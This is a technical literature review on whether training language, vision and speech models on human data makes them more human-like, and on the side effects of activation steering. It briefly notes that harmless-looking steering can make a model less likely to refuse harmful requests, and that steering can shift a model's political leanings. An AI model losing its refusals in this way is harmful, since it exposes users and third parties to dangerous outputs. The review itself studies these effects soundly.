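Coarse judgments seem to matter more than fine ones for making models easier to understand. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) call a feature interpretable if people who have seen what activates it can predict where it will activate in a new picture. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares how interpretable vision models are with how well they agree with people on THINGS, Levels and NIGHTS. Models that agreed more with people on coarse similarity were also more interpretable, but agreement on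 fine visual detail was not linked to interpretability.

That result is only a correlation across models, and it fits poorly with other findings. Colin and colleagues found that models trained on category labels were more interpretable than self-supervised ones, which learn from pictures without labels. But on the coarse triplets in Levels, the classifiers trained on labels scored lowest of all the original models, and the two self-supervised models scored highest.

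## Do language and speech models trained on human data become more human-like elsewhere?

Training on human data can make a language or speech model more human-like on other tasks, but the gains depend heavily on what those tasks share with the training. A language model trained on people's ratings of Dutch words gave much more human-like ratings of new English words, while one trained on multiple-choice questions about the senses hardly improved at rating. Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, predicted choices in experiments outside its training data, but part of its success seems to come from habits in how people press buttons. Speech models trained to predict brain activity improved on most of the speech tasks tested. On two of those tasks, training them to imitate a text model helped about as much.

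The vision models in the last section learned from similarity judgments. The three projects in this section used word ratings, experimental choices and brain recordings, so they test whether training on other kinds of human data carries over to other tasks.

### Rating words in another language or format

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026; not the team behind AxBench) ran the tests closest to the training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, on ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through their senses and actions. The English ratings run from 0 to 5 on six sensory features, such as sight and taste, and five motor features, such as hand and mouth actions. "Shouter", for example, scores high on hearing and mouth action. The Dutch ratings cover only the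 six sensory features.

The researchers matched 3,930 Dutch words with English translations, then used 2,358 pairs for training and the other 1,572 for testing. A model trained in Dutch therefore had to rate English words whose Dutch translations were not in its training data. They treated each word's ratings as its coordinates and compared the models with people by representational similarity analysis:

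| Training data | English words, all 11 features | Dutch words, 6 sensory features | English words, 5 motor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.192 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 | – |
| Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 | 0.345 |
| Multiple-choice questions | – | – | 0.140 |

Training in Dutch produced 72% of the improvement on English words that training in English did. In the other direction, the figure was 87%. The difference may have little to do with language, because the English test includes the five motor features, which the Dutch training did not include.

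That model still improved on the motor features, though much less than on the full set. Sensory and motor ratings probably overlap enough to explain the improvement. People both touch hammers and use them with their hands, so learning to rate hammers high for touch should help a model predict their rating for hand action.

However, all these tests used the same question. The researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience a concept "by seeing", for instance. For Dutch words, they changed the word and told the model to answer as a native speaker of Dutch, but apparently left the rest of the prompt in English.

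Most of the benefit disappeared when the task format changed between training and testing. One version of the model was trained on multiple-choice questions about sights, sounds, textures, tastes and smells, then tested on ratings. The match between its ratings and people's on motor features rose only from 0.105 to 0.140. On 5 of the 11 features, its ratings were no closer to people's than the original model's were.

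Wu and colleagues conclude that the learning objective matters, not just exposure to human knowledge. But the question-trained model had only 800 training examples, compared with 14,148 for the Dutch ratings and 25,938 for the English ones. It might have transferred better with 20 or 30 times as many questions. The researchers also don't report whether training on ratings helped with the questions, which would better test whether the ratings taught the model something general about the senses.

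### Did the model learn a representation or a way of answering?

Some of the improvement probably came from learning how people use the scale. Wu and colleagues measured the straight-line distance *d* between a model's ratings of a word and people's, and converted it to a similarity of 1/(1 + *d*). Training on English ratings raised the average similarity from 0.16 to 0.41, while training on questions left it at 0.16. If the error is spread evenly over the 11 features, a similarity of 0.16 corresponds to an error of about 1.6 points per feature, and 0.41 to about 0.4 points. People rated most words below 1 for taste and smell, so a model that usually answered 2 could remove much of its error by answering 0, without knowing which words have a taste.

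Training on English ratings changed which words the model rated highly. After training, the model's ranking of the words correlated with people's at above 0.8 on 7 of the 11 features. Learning the scale can't explain the higher correlations on individual features, because lowering every rating by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

Even so, the model might already have had the relevant information. Before training, its ratings for sight correlated with people's at −0.08, but it is hard to believe that GPT-4o-mini encodes nothing about which things people can see. More plausibly, it didn't use this information as people do when asked for a number, and training on people's ratings taught it to.

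Wu and colleagues infer that training on ratings reorganised the model's representations, while training on questions mostly reinforced the existing ones. They ranked words by how closely each model's ratings matched people's. The ranking for the model trained on English ratings had almost no correlation with the original model's (−0.047), while the question-trained model's ranking was much closer to it (0.656).

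But they calculated all these scores from the models' answers, because OpenAI's service doesn't return activations. If the original model's errors came mainly from misusing the scale and the trained model's errors came from something else, the two rankings could be unrelated even if the activations had barely changed. The results therefore show that a human-like way of answering one type of question carried over to new words, another language and related features, but not that the model's internal similarity structure became more human-like. The poor transfer from questions to ratings gives some reason to doubt that it did.

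### Centaur on unfamiliar experiments

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) had a much broader training set. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts cover more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning categories. Each transcript describes in words what a participant saw and did. They trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the model's own, and scored the model only on its predictions of the participants' responses.

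The measure of success is the negative log-likelihood, which has the same form as the alignment loss for the vision transforms. Lower scores are better. A perfect prediction scores 0, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists designed for the particular task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
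|---|---|---|---|
| New people in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

To test a new cover story, Binz and colleagues used the two-step task, in which a first choice leads to a second and then perhaps to a reward. The training data described the task as a journey by spaceship in search of treasure, and the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur's advantage over Llama was nearly as large as it was for new people in familiar experiments, though the underlying task was the same.

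The test with a third option involved repeated choices between three sources of reward. The training data included several such tasks with two options and some with more than three, but none with exactly three, so the new task lay between familiar ones. The psychologists' model did badly on it, scoring not far from the 1.10 that random guessing would get, so the comparison with Llama is more informative than the one with this model.

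Of these tests, logical reasoning is the furthest from the training data, because Binz and colleagues deliberately excluded all experiments on it. The questions were based on the Law School Admission Test. Centaur again did better than Llama, but neither scored well. The real test has five options per question. If the experiment also used five options and recorded only the answers, giving each option equal probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

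A model can also improve on such a test just by becoming less confident. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other four options. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 95% would score 1.78. If it lowers this to 60%, its score improves to 1.23, although its reasoning hasn't changed. Expecting people to make mistakes is a human-like adjustment in a model of behaviour and could help in many experiments, but it is weak evidence that the model reasons as people do.

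Binz and colleagues also report better predictions in six further types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. Centaur also predicted how long people took to respond, without being trained to do so. In regressions on nearly 4 million response times, the entropy, or uncertainty, of Centaur's predictions explained 58% of the variation, compared with 40% for Llama's. As with AligNet, training on people's choices seems to have made the model better at predicting when people hesitate.

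Centaur kept its scores on standard machine-learning benchmarks and improved on some, which suggests that training on human data did not damage its other abilities, at least those the benchmarks measure.

### Habits in people's choices

Much of this transfer could come from people's tendency to repeat their last choice or alternate between options, which is common in long experiments. If someone repeats the last choice 80% of the time, a model that predicts from this rate alone would score 0.50, about the same as Centaur's 0.51 on the magic carpets. The actual repetition rate may be quite different, but such a habit could carry over to almost any experiment with repeated choices, whatever its story or subject.

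Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* presents evidence for this explanation. They separated the information about the task from the history of choices and found that Centaur beat the psychologists' models even with no task description. In other tasks, without the history, Centaur did worse than those models.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They altered the transcripts in three ways:

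- They removed the instructions and kept the description of what happened on each trial. Centaur still predicted choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur ignored the order and again beat the psychologists' models on all four.
- They removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four.

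Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The test in which the model saw only the choices supports the claim about statistical cues. A sequence of letters doesn't contain information about what the options were or which ones were rewarded, so any success must come from patterns in the sequence.

The other two tests are less convincing. In the gardening task, for example, a trial still describes the tree, the choice and the points it earned, so a reader could work out most of the rules. In the test with the order to output J, Centaur is still meant to predict what a participant did next. If the transcript shows someone pressing other keys despite the order, the best prediction is that this person will keep ignoring it.

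Centaur also did significantly better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones. Without the correct instructions, it beat Llama on only two of the four tasks and lost its clear advantage from fine-tuning on the other two. So it must use the context to some extent. The critics have shown that habits in choice sequences explain part of Centaur's success, but not that they explain its transfer to logical reasoning or moral decisions, which Liu and Ding didn't test.

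Other critics looked for human limitations that Centaur should share if it works like a mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Science* (2025) reported that it could recall far more digits than people can. These failures are informative because limited memory affects what people do in many tasks. Centaur learned to predict choices that people made under this limit, but it didn't acquire the limit.

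In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues add that predicting behaviour is different from explaining it, and that Binz and colleagues never put the model through severe tests, though they consider the collection of experiments valuable. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Binz and colleagues had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's results by publication. It also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study. He thinks the broader research programme "is not refuted", because Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with its context intact. But he also thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof.

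### Did Centaur also become more brain-like?

Binz and colleagues tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. They used recordings of 94 people playing the two-step task, with cover stories absent from Centaur's training data. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression to predict brain activity from a model's activations. Centaur's activations consistently predicted brain activity better than Llama's did.

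This comparison uses activations, so it is more direct evidence of a change in representation than anything in the word-rating study. It is also a before-and-after comparison of the same network. However, Centaur had trained on other versions of the game that people played in the scanner. It may have learned to keep better track of rewards and previous choices, which also affect brain activity. The improvement could then be specific to such tasks.

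Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question whether training on human choices is necessary. They gave other language models background documents about the structure of the two-step task, without training them on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models without task-specific fine-tuning also matched brain activity closely.

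This comparison is with other models, so it doesn't contradict the finding that fine-tuning improved Llama. But it suggests that a capable model with the right information can get similar scores without learning from millions of human choices. Da Pelo and colleagues also object to treating a match in behaviour or brain activity as evidence of a shared mechanism, because two systems can respond to the same features of a task in different ways.

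### Speech models trained on brain recordings

In brain-tuning, researchers train a model on brain activity and then test it on practical tasks. Participants listen to stories in a scanner without being asked for judgments or choices, and the model learns to predict their brain activity from the sound.

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*, applied the method to three speech models with about 90 million weights each: Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes sound. The brain recordings came from eight people who each listened to 27 stories, or 6.4 hours of audio. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each person, using 24 stories for training and keeping one for the final test. Training reduces the squared error (*r* − *r̂*)² between the activity recorded at each point in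 the brain, *r*, and the model's prediction, *r̂*.

They then measured brain alignment by fitting a new regression to predict the recordings from each model's activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity during the test story, divided by an estimate of how predictable the activity is. Brain-tuning raised this score by about 30% for Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in regions that process the meaning of language. It did not significantly change the score for Whisper in those regions, or for any of the models in the primary auditory regions, which handle simpler properties of sound.

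They also checked whether the models were predicting activity in the language regions from sound alone. They removed the part of the activations that simple features of speech, such as its frequencies and sequences of phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), could predict, and measured how much the score fell. The score fell less after brain-tuning in all three models, so the tuned models' similarity to these brain regions depends less on the sound of the words.

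In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained one copy each of Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on brain recordings from three people, who had each heard about 16 hours of stories. For those three, alignment on a held-out story rose by up to 50%. Alignment also rose for five people whose recordings were not used in tuning. For these new listeners, the tuned models needed only about a fifth of the recordings to match the original models' best score. Each new person still needed a separate regression, so tuning helps by making the models' activations more useful for that regression.

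A stricter test used both new listeners and a new story, with recordings from another project in which 16 people heard a 56-minute piece of fiction. The tuned Wav2vec 2.0 again predicted activity in the language regions better than the original did, and came close to a version trained on those same 16 people. This is good evidence that the training captured something listeners have in common. Alignment fell slightly in the auditory cortex, perhaps because the much larger language regions dominated the training, or because the researchers measured alignment in later layers, which represent less about sound.

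### Which speech tasks improved?

Brain-tuning improved Moussa and colleagues' models on five of six tasks: transcribing speech, recognising single words, identifying phonemes, classifying sentences by type, and matching a request to an action, such as "wake me up at eight o'clock" to setting an alarm. They ran the transcription test only on Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. On the sixth task, recognising a speaker's emotion, one model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse.

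Emotion depends a lot on tone of voice, so a model that learns to give more weight to meaning might lose some of the relevant detail. But the loss was small, and the later layers lost only a little information about basic acoustic properties.

Several controls make it unlikely that just any further training would have produced these gains:

| Training target | Result |
|---|---|
| Brain activity recorded during different audio | Worse than brain-tuning, and lower brain alignment than the original model |
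| The same stories, with the model's original training objective | About the same as the original model |
| Activations of a larger speech model | As good as or better than the original, but usually worse than brain-tuning |
| Activations of a text model (GPT-2 or Llama 2) | Better than the original on phonemes and sentence type |

The first control matters most for the human data. It paired real brain recordings with the wrong sounds, so the benefit depends on how people's brains responded to what they heard.

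Imitating Llama 2 helped Wav2vec 2.0 slightly more than brain-tuning did on phonemes and sentence type, the tasks where brain-tuning helped most. Moussa and Toneva later found that brain-tuning on more people and stories could match this kind of training, but not that it was clearly better. Brain-tuning did better on brain alignment itself, where the benefit of imitating Llama 2 levelled off at a lower score. On practical tasks, brain-tuning may help by adding information about language that a text model can also supply. Similarly, in AligNet's control experiment, a teacher without human choices produced most of the improvement in one-shot learning.

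The claim that brain-tuning improves the models' understanding of meaning also rests on a generous definition of a semantic task. Moussa and colleagues count identifying sentence type as one, but the types differ in the sounds they contain, not in meaning. They argue that text models encode meaning and that imitating them helps with this task. But text models also encode which words tend to occur together, which could help a speech model work out what someone said. The improvement in matching requests to actions is better evidence, since the model has to connect a whole sentence with its purpose.

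Whisper's performance on the tasks improved substantially even though its overall brain alignment didn't increase significantly, which makes it harder to argue that greater alignment caused the practical gains. Moussa and colleagues could reply that Whisper came to rely less on simple sound features when predicting activity in language regions, and that this change matters more than the total score. That is possible, but then a higher alignment score alone would be a poor guide to which models will improve.

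Most of the task scores are also averages over a model's layers. An average can rise because weak layers improve while the best one stays the same, but someone building a speech system would normally use the best layer or combine several. Transcription is an exception, because the researchers fine-tuned the whole model for it. The brain-tuned versions still did better.

The later study tested only phonemes and sentence type. Performance never fell below the original models' on either task, which Moussa and Toneva say rules out catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old abilities. But these tasks had gained the most in the earlier experiments, so damage was unlikely to show up there. Emotion recognition would have been a better check, particularly because the later study trained on more than twice as much audio per person.

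The practical value for larger models is also uncertain. In the earlier study, the gains grew with more recordings but shrank as the models got bigger. A brain-tuned HuBERT with 90 million weights came close to an ordinary version with 320 million, both in brain alignment and on the tasks. A larger model may therefore already learn from audio much of what the small model gained from brain recordings.

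## How much does activation steering change behaviour it was not aimed at?

Activation steering usually changes many behaviours besides the one it targets. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open language models on about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and scored the replies on 67 behaviours. On average, a steering vector significantly changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target, depending on the model. Most of these changes were small, and many were part of a single pattern in which replies became more elaborate or more terse.

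The 67 behaviours include asking clarifying questions, using analogies and showing empathy, but none is a similarity judgment, so the study is only indirect evidence about steering toward human similarity. It is most relevant to the vectors that Studdiford and colleagues used to steer models toward size or kind, because both groups of researchers added differences between activations to the residual stream.

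### How the cross-effect matrix works

Ong and colleagues made each steering vector by difference-in-means, using about 50 pairs of prompts. They scaled it to length 1 and added it at one middle layer, at every position in the prompt and the reply:

*h* → *h* + α*n**v*

Here *h* stands for the activations, *v* for the vector, *n* for the typical length of the activations at that layer and α for the strength. A negative α suppresses the behaviour.

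A strong enough push makes any model write nonsense, which would affect almost every score. For each vector, the researchers therefore looked for the widest range of α over which the replies stayed coherent. The replies could not be too repetitive, and their perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is for the unsteered model, could rise by at most 20%. They then measured the side effects in four steps:

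1. They picked five evenly spaced strengths within the range.
2. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times, which gave 20 replies per prompt. The prompts ranged from vague requests ("Book me a flight.") to broken code and angry customers.
3. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, acted as judge and scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt and behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased, then averaged the slopes over the prompts.

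Each average slope is one entry in the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for every steered behaviour and a column for every scored one. Multiplying the slope by the width of the α range gives the change in score from the strongest suppression to the strongest promotion. For example, if a score rises by 10 points per unit of α and the range runs from −0.02 to 0.02, the change is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 points.

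Some vectors did not reliably change even the behaviour they were aimed at, so the researchers counted side effects only for the 47 to 52 that did. They called a side effect significant if the average slope was large relative to its variation across prompts, after correcting for testing more than 3,000 pairs in each model. They used about 128,000 replies per model to build the matrix.

### Many side effects, one main pattern

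| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that changed their own behaviour | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A change of 0.20 to 0.25 is about 7% to 8% of the distance from 1 to 4, which a user might not notice in a single reply. The experiment could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 0.10, so some of the remaining pairs may also have slight side effects. But on the two larger models, a tenth of the significant effects exceeded 0.75 points. The strongest effect on Gemma-3-4B came from steering the model to explain its policies more clearly, which raised initiative by 1.09 points.

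Adding random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The side effects therefore seem to come from the vectors' particular directions rather than from disturbing the activations in general. However, this control covered only six cells and used a single random seed.

The side effects also largely followed a single pattern, which explained about 64% of the variance in each model. If it explained all of the variance, every entry in the matrix would be a product *a*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub>, where *a*<sub>i</sub> is how strongly vector *i* produces the pattern and *b*<sub>j</sub> is how much the pattern changes behaviour *j*. At one end of the pattern, the model showed more initiative, gave more examples and built up its explanations step by step, while at the other it gave short, punchy answers.

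The judge probably did not create this pattern by giving longer replies higher scores on many behaviours. In replies from the unsteered models, the main pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, and the effect of steering on length accounted for at most 19% of the variance in side effects. The pattern also remained after Ong and colleagues removed the judge's usual response to length from the scores. About half of the significant side effects had mostly other causes, so controlling how elaborate the replies are would not prevent all of them.

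The triplet task would not show whether a size vector also makes a model's replies more elaborate, because the model answers with the name of one object. The vector could still change the model's replies in ordinary conversation.

It is less certain that people would notice the changes the judge scored. A second language model ranked the replies much as the judge did, with a correlation of 0.93. One of the researchers also rated replies for 15 behaviours, using ratings drafted by a language model and without seeing the judge's scores. The researcher's agreement with the judge reached the planned threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours and was as low as 0.30 for at least one.

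Several studies have found that harmless-looking steering can also make a model less safe by making it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Why similar directions don't predict side effects well

Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors only weakly predicted whether steering toward one would promote the other. They fitted a line that predicted side effects from cosine similarity, leaving out one behaviour at a time and then predicting its effects. Cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models.

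The best of several modified versions reached 23%. But correcting for how ordinary activations vary helped on the Gemma models and not on Qwen, so choosing a version would require measuring the side effects first.

One problem is that cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects are not. Among pairs in which steering each behaviour significantly changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. On Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer includes what isn't known, while an answer that focuses on uncertainty covers less of the question. Most of these reversals also passed a stricter test of both effects, including all 39 on Gemma-3-4B.

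Asymmetry can be only part of the explanation. Any square matrix *M* splits into a symmetric part, (*M*<sub>ij</sub> + *M*<sub>ji</sub>)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (*M*<sub>ij</sub> − *M*<sub>ji</sub>)/2. The antisymmetric part accounts for 35% to 41% of the sum of the squared entries, so an ideal symmetric measure could still explain roughly 60% of that sum. Cosine similarity explains far less. It compares the vectors where they enter the network, but their effects also depend on how later layers process them.

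### A rule for forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues tried to account for those layers. They describe the steered behaviour by its steering vector *v*, and the behaviour to be forecast by a probe *r*, a direction that predicts the judge's score from activations four or five layers later. Between the two is a matrix *W* that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast is

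effect = (*Wv*) · *r*.

They learned both *W* and *r* from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, without any steering.

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers and the steering vector is *v* = (1, 0). If *W* maps *v* to (1, 0.5), applying the probe *r* = (0, 1) to the result gives 0.5, so the rule predicts that steering will promote the second behaviour. Comparing *v* with *r* directly would predict no effect, because they are at right angles.

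The rule can also predict effects with opposite signs in the two directions. Suppose the second behaviour's steering vector is (0, 1), *W* turns it into (−0.4, 1), and the probe for the first behaviour is (1, 0). The probe then gives −0.4, so steering toward the second behaviour suppresses the first, even though steering toward the first promotes the second. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is 0 in either order.

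To test the rule, the researchers held back one behaviour at a time and correlated the predicted order of its side effects with the measured order. These are the ranges across the three models, for the behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably:

| Method | New steered behaviour | New scored behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of steering vectors | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Direct comparison of *v* and *r* | 0.25–0.34 | 0.22–0.29 |
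| Forecasting rule, (*Wv*) · *r* | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47–0.52 | 0.32–0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.89 |

The rule works better than comparing directions but is still far from the limit. Copying a measured behaviour works better than the rule, but it requires building most of the matrix first.

For the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the rule got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right on the pairs it flagged, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The rule's main advantages over cosine are that it ranks the side effects better and covers more behaviours. A probe can recognise a behaviour in ordinary text even if no steering vector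 can produce it.

The rule also misses most of the largest effects. It flagged only about a fifth of the largest tenth, although it predicted the sign of those correctly at least 90% of the time. The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is scored than on which is steered. The scored behaviour alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in size, while the steered behaviour alone explains 5% to 15%. A list of behaviours that tend to change under any steering, if earlier experiments have produced one, would therefore be a better guide to what to check first.

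Most of the rule's errors seem to come from the probes, because the forecasts improved noticeably on only one of the three models when the researchers replaced *Wv* with the change in activations measured during real steering. A probe learned from ordinary replies may not work well on activations that steering has altered. AxBench showed a similar gap between detecting a concept and producing it.

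### What happens when steering is too strong

Ong and colleagues kept to strengths at which the replies stayed coherent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, studied what happens beyond them. They used pairs of opposite answers to the same question, such as a positive and a negative review of a restaurant, and calculated how probable each answer was for the steered model. If these probabilities are *P*<sub>+</sub> and *P*<sub>−</sub>, then

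preference = log(*P*<sub>+</sub> / *P*<sub>−</sub>)

utility = log((*P*<sub>+</sub> + *P*<sub>−</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>+</sub> − *P*<sub>−</sub>)).

Preference measures how much more likely the model is to give the positive answer than the negative one. Utility measures how likely it is to give one of these two sensible answers.

Steering can raise preference while making both answers less likely. Suppose it reduces the probability of the positive answer from 8% to 1.9% and that of the negative answer from 2% to 0.1%. Preference rises from 1.4 to 2.9, but utility falls from −2.2 to −3.9. The positive answer is now 19 times as likely as the negative one, but only about a quarter as likely as it was before steering.

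In the experiments, preference at first rose steadily with steering strength and then levelled off. Utility was highest with almost no steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues explain this by supposing that a model's usual activations occupy a limited region, which they call a manifold. They suppose that strong steering moves activations out of this region, while weak steering keeps them near it. The later layers learned to process activations from the region, so they handle others less reliably.

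They represent the loss of reliability at strength *m* by

*D*(*m*) = (1 + (*m* − *m*₀)² / *L*)<sup>−*p*</sup>,

where *m*₀ is the strength at which the activations are closest to the region, and *L* and *p* control how quickly reliability falls. They model preference as (α*m* + β)*D*(*m*) + *b* and utility as a constant multiple of *D*(*m*) plus another constant. Here α measures how well the steering direction matches the preference.

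With *m*₀ = 0, *L* = 4, *p* = ½, α = 1 and the constants β and *b* at 0, the formula gives:

| Strength *m* | Reliability *D*(*m*) | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.94 |

Going from 4 to 8 adds only 0.15 to preference but removes almost half of the remaining reliability.

These curves usually explained more than 95% of the variance in the data. But the formula has separate values of *m*₀, *L* and *p* for positive and negative strengths, so the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers and can fit many smooth shapes. Xu and colleagues also assume that the region exists instead of measuring how far steering takes the activations from it. The good fit is therefore only weak evidence for their explanation.

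Xu and colleagues found similar curves for LoRA and for direct changes to one part of the network's weights when they scaled the learned change up or down. If the explanation is right, training a model on human judgments could also push its activations out of the region. The penalties that kept the vision models close to their original representations or weights may have helped for this reason, although Xu and colleagues tested only language models.

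Leaving the region could explain why a strongly steered model starts to write nonsense, but not why a mild push toward thoroughness changes how much uncertainty a model discloses while its text stays coherent. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) suggest in *SteeringSafety* that networks store more concepts than they have separate directions for, so moving along one direction shifts others too. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

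### Why the same vector can work on one prompt and fail on another

A steering vector's effect can vary widely between prompts, even on the behaviour it targets, and an average can hide this variation. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with two chat models. For each question, they measured how quickly the model's preference for the target answer rose as they increased the steering strength. In several sets, steering moved the model away from the target answer on almost half the questions.

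Part of the problem was the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was labelled A and others when it was labelled B, although the training examples used both labels equally often. These vectors may partly encode a preference for a letter. The vectors for size and kind could have a similar weakness, because Studdiford and colleagues also took them from prompts in a fixed format.

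Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Vectors that had worked well before generally still worked, but usually less strongly. They carried over best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a practical problem because people often use steering to get behaviour a model wouldn't otherwise show.

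*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigated why steering vectors are unreliable, using 36 datasets of this kind. Vectors were more reliable when they were made from activation differences that pointed in similar directions. For instance, if half of the differences are (1, 2) and the other half (1, −2), the average is (1, 0), which matches neither half well (cosine similarity 0.45). Vectors were also more reliable when they clearly separated the activations for the two possible answers.

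Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour. This fits a finding by Giallanza and colleagues, who trained a small network in which the direction for size differed between animals and musical instruments. Braun also found that vectors trained on different styles of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, which is another reason not to judge a vector's effects by its direction alone.

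The side effects in the cross-effect matrix are averages too. On Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues subtracted each pair's average effect and compared what remained across the six types of prompt. These differences were hard to reproduce, correlating at only 0.28 between two halves of the data. The matrix therefore can't be used to predict how a vector will affect a particular reply, only its general tendency.

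### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest protection against side effects is to reject vectors that change the model's output too much on ordinary prompts. Siu and colleagues used this approach when comparing five steering methods on three models, with targets that included reducing invented facts and social bias. They discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed next-word probabilities too much on everyday instructions. Without this filter, steering was often more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled.

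Even with the filter, steering typically changed social behaviours (such as agreeing uncritically with the user) and moral and political judgments by more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% in the other models. Steering models away from inventing facts shifted their political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, so anyone who tested only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

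Another approach is to choose the change in activations more carefully. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for new activations *x* that match the target direction by a fixed amount and have the same length as the original activations *h*. Among these, their method, COAST, tries to find the one with the least

damage = average of (*a* · (*x* − *h*))²,

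where *a* runs over activations from ordinary text. A change is costly if it lies along a direction that the model uses a lot.

In a small example, suppose the original activations are (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the target is the first number. Damage is the sum of the squared changes to the other two numbers, with the second number weighted ten times as heavily as the third. Adding 0.75 to the first number and then scaling the list back to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), so the damage is 10 × 0.12² + 0.16² ≈ 0.17. COAST would give approximately (0.6, 0.58, 0.55), which has the same amount of the target but changes the second number less, so the damage is about 0.07.

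COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain addition on six short benchmarks when both steered equally well. But almost all of this advantage seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed. A simpler method, Slerp, also keeps the length fixed but treats every direction the same. Its average accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of COAST's in all four models, and slightly higher in two of them.

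Nguyen and colleagues also report that, in one model, the correlation between their damage score and accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark. The comparison included many steering strengths, and stronger steering tends to both increase the damage and reduce accuracy, so a cruder measure of how far the activations had moved might have correlated with accuracy nearly as strongly.

Training the vector can also help. Xu and colleagues' SPLIT method rewards a vector for increasing preference and penalises it for making either of the two sensible answers less likely. On ten AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-9B, its vectors scored 1.65 out of 2, compared with 1.06 for difference-in-means and 1.56 for the next-best method that trains a vector. The AxBench score doesn't show whether SPLIT reduces side effects on unrelated behaviour.

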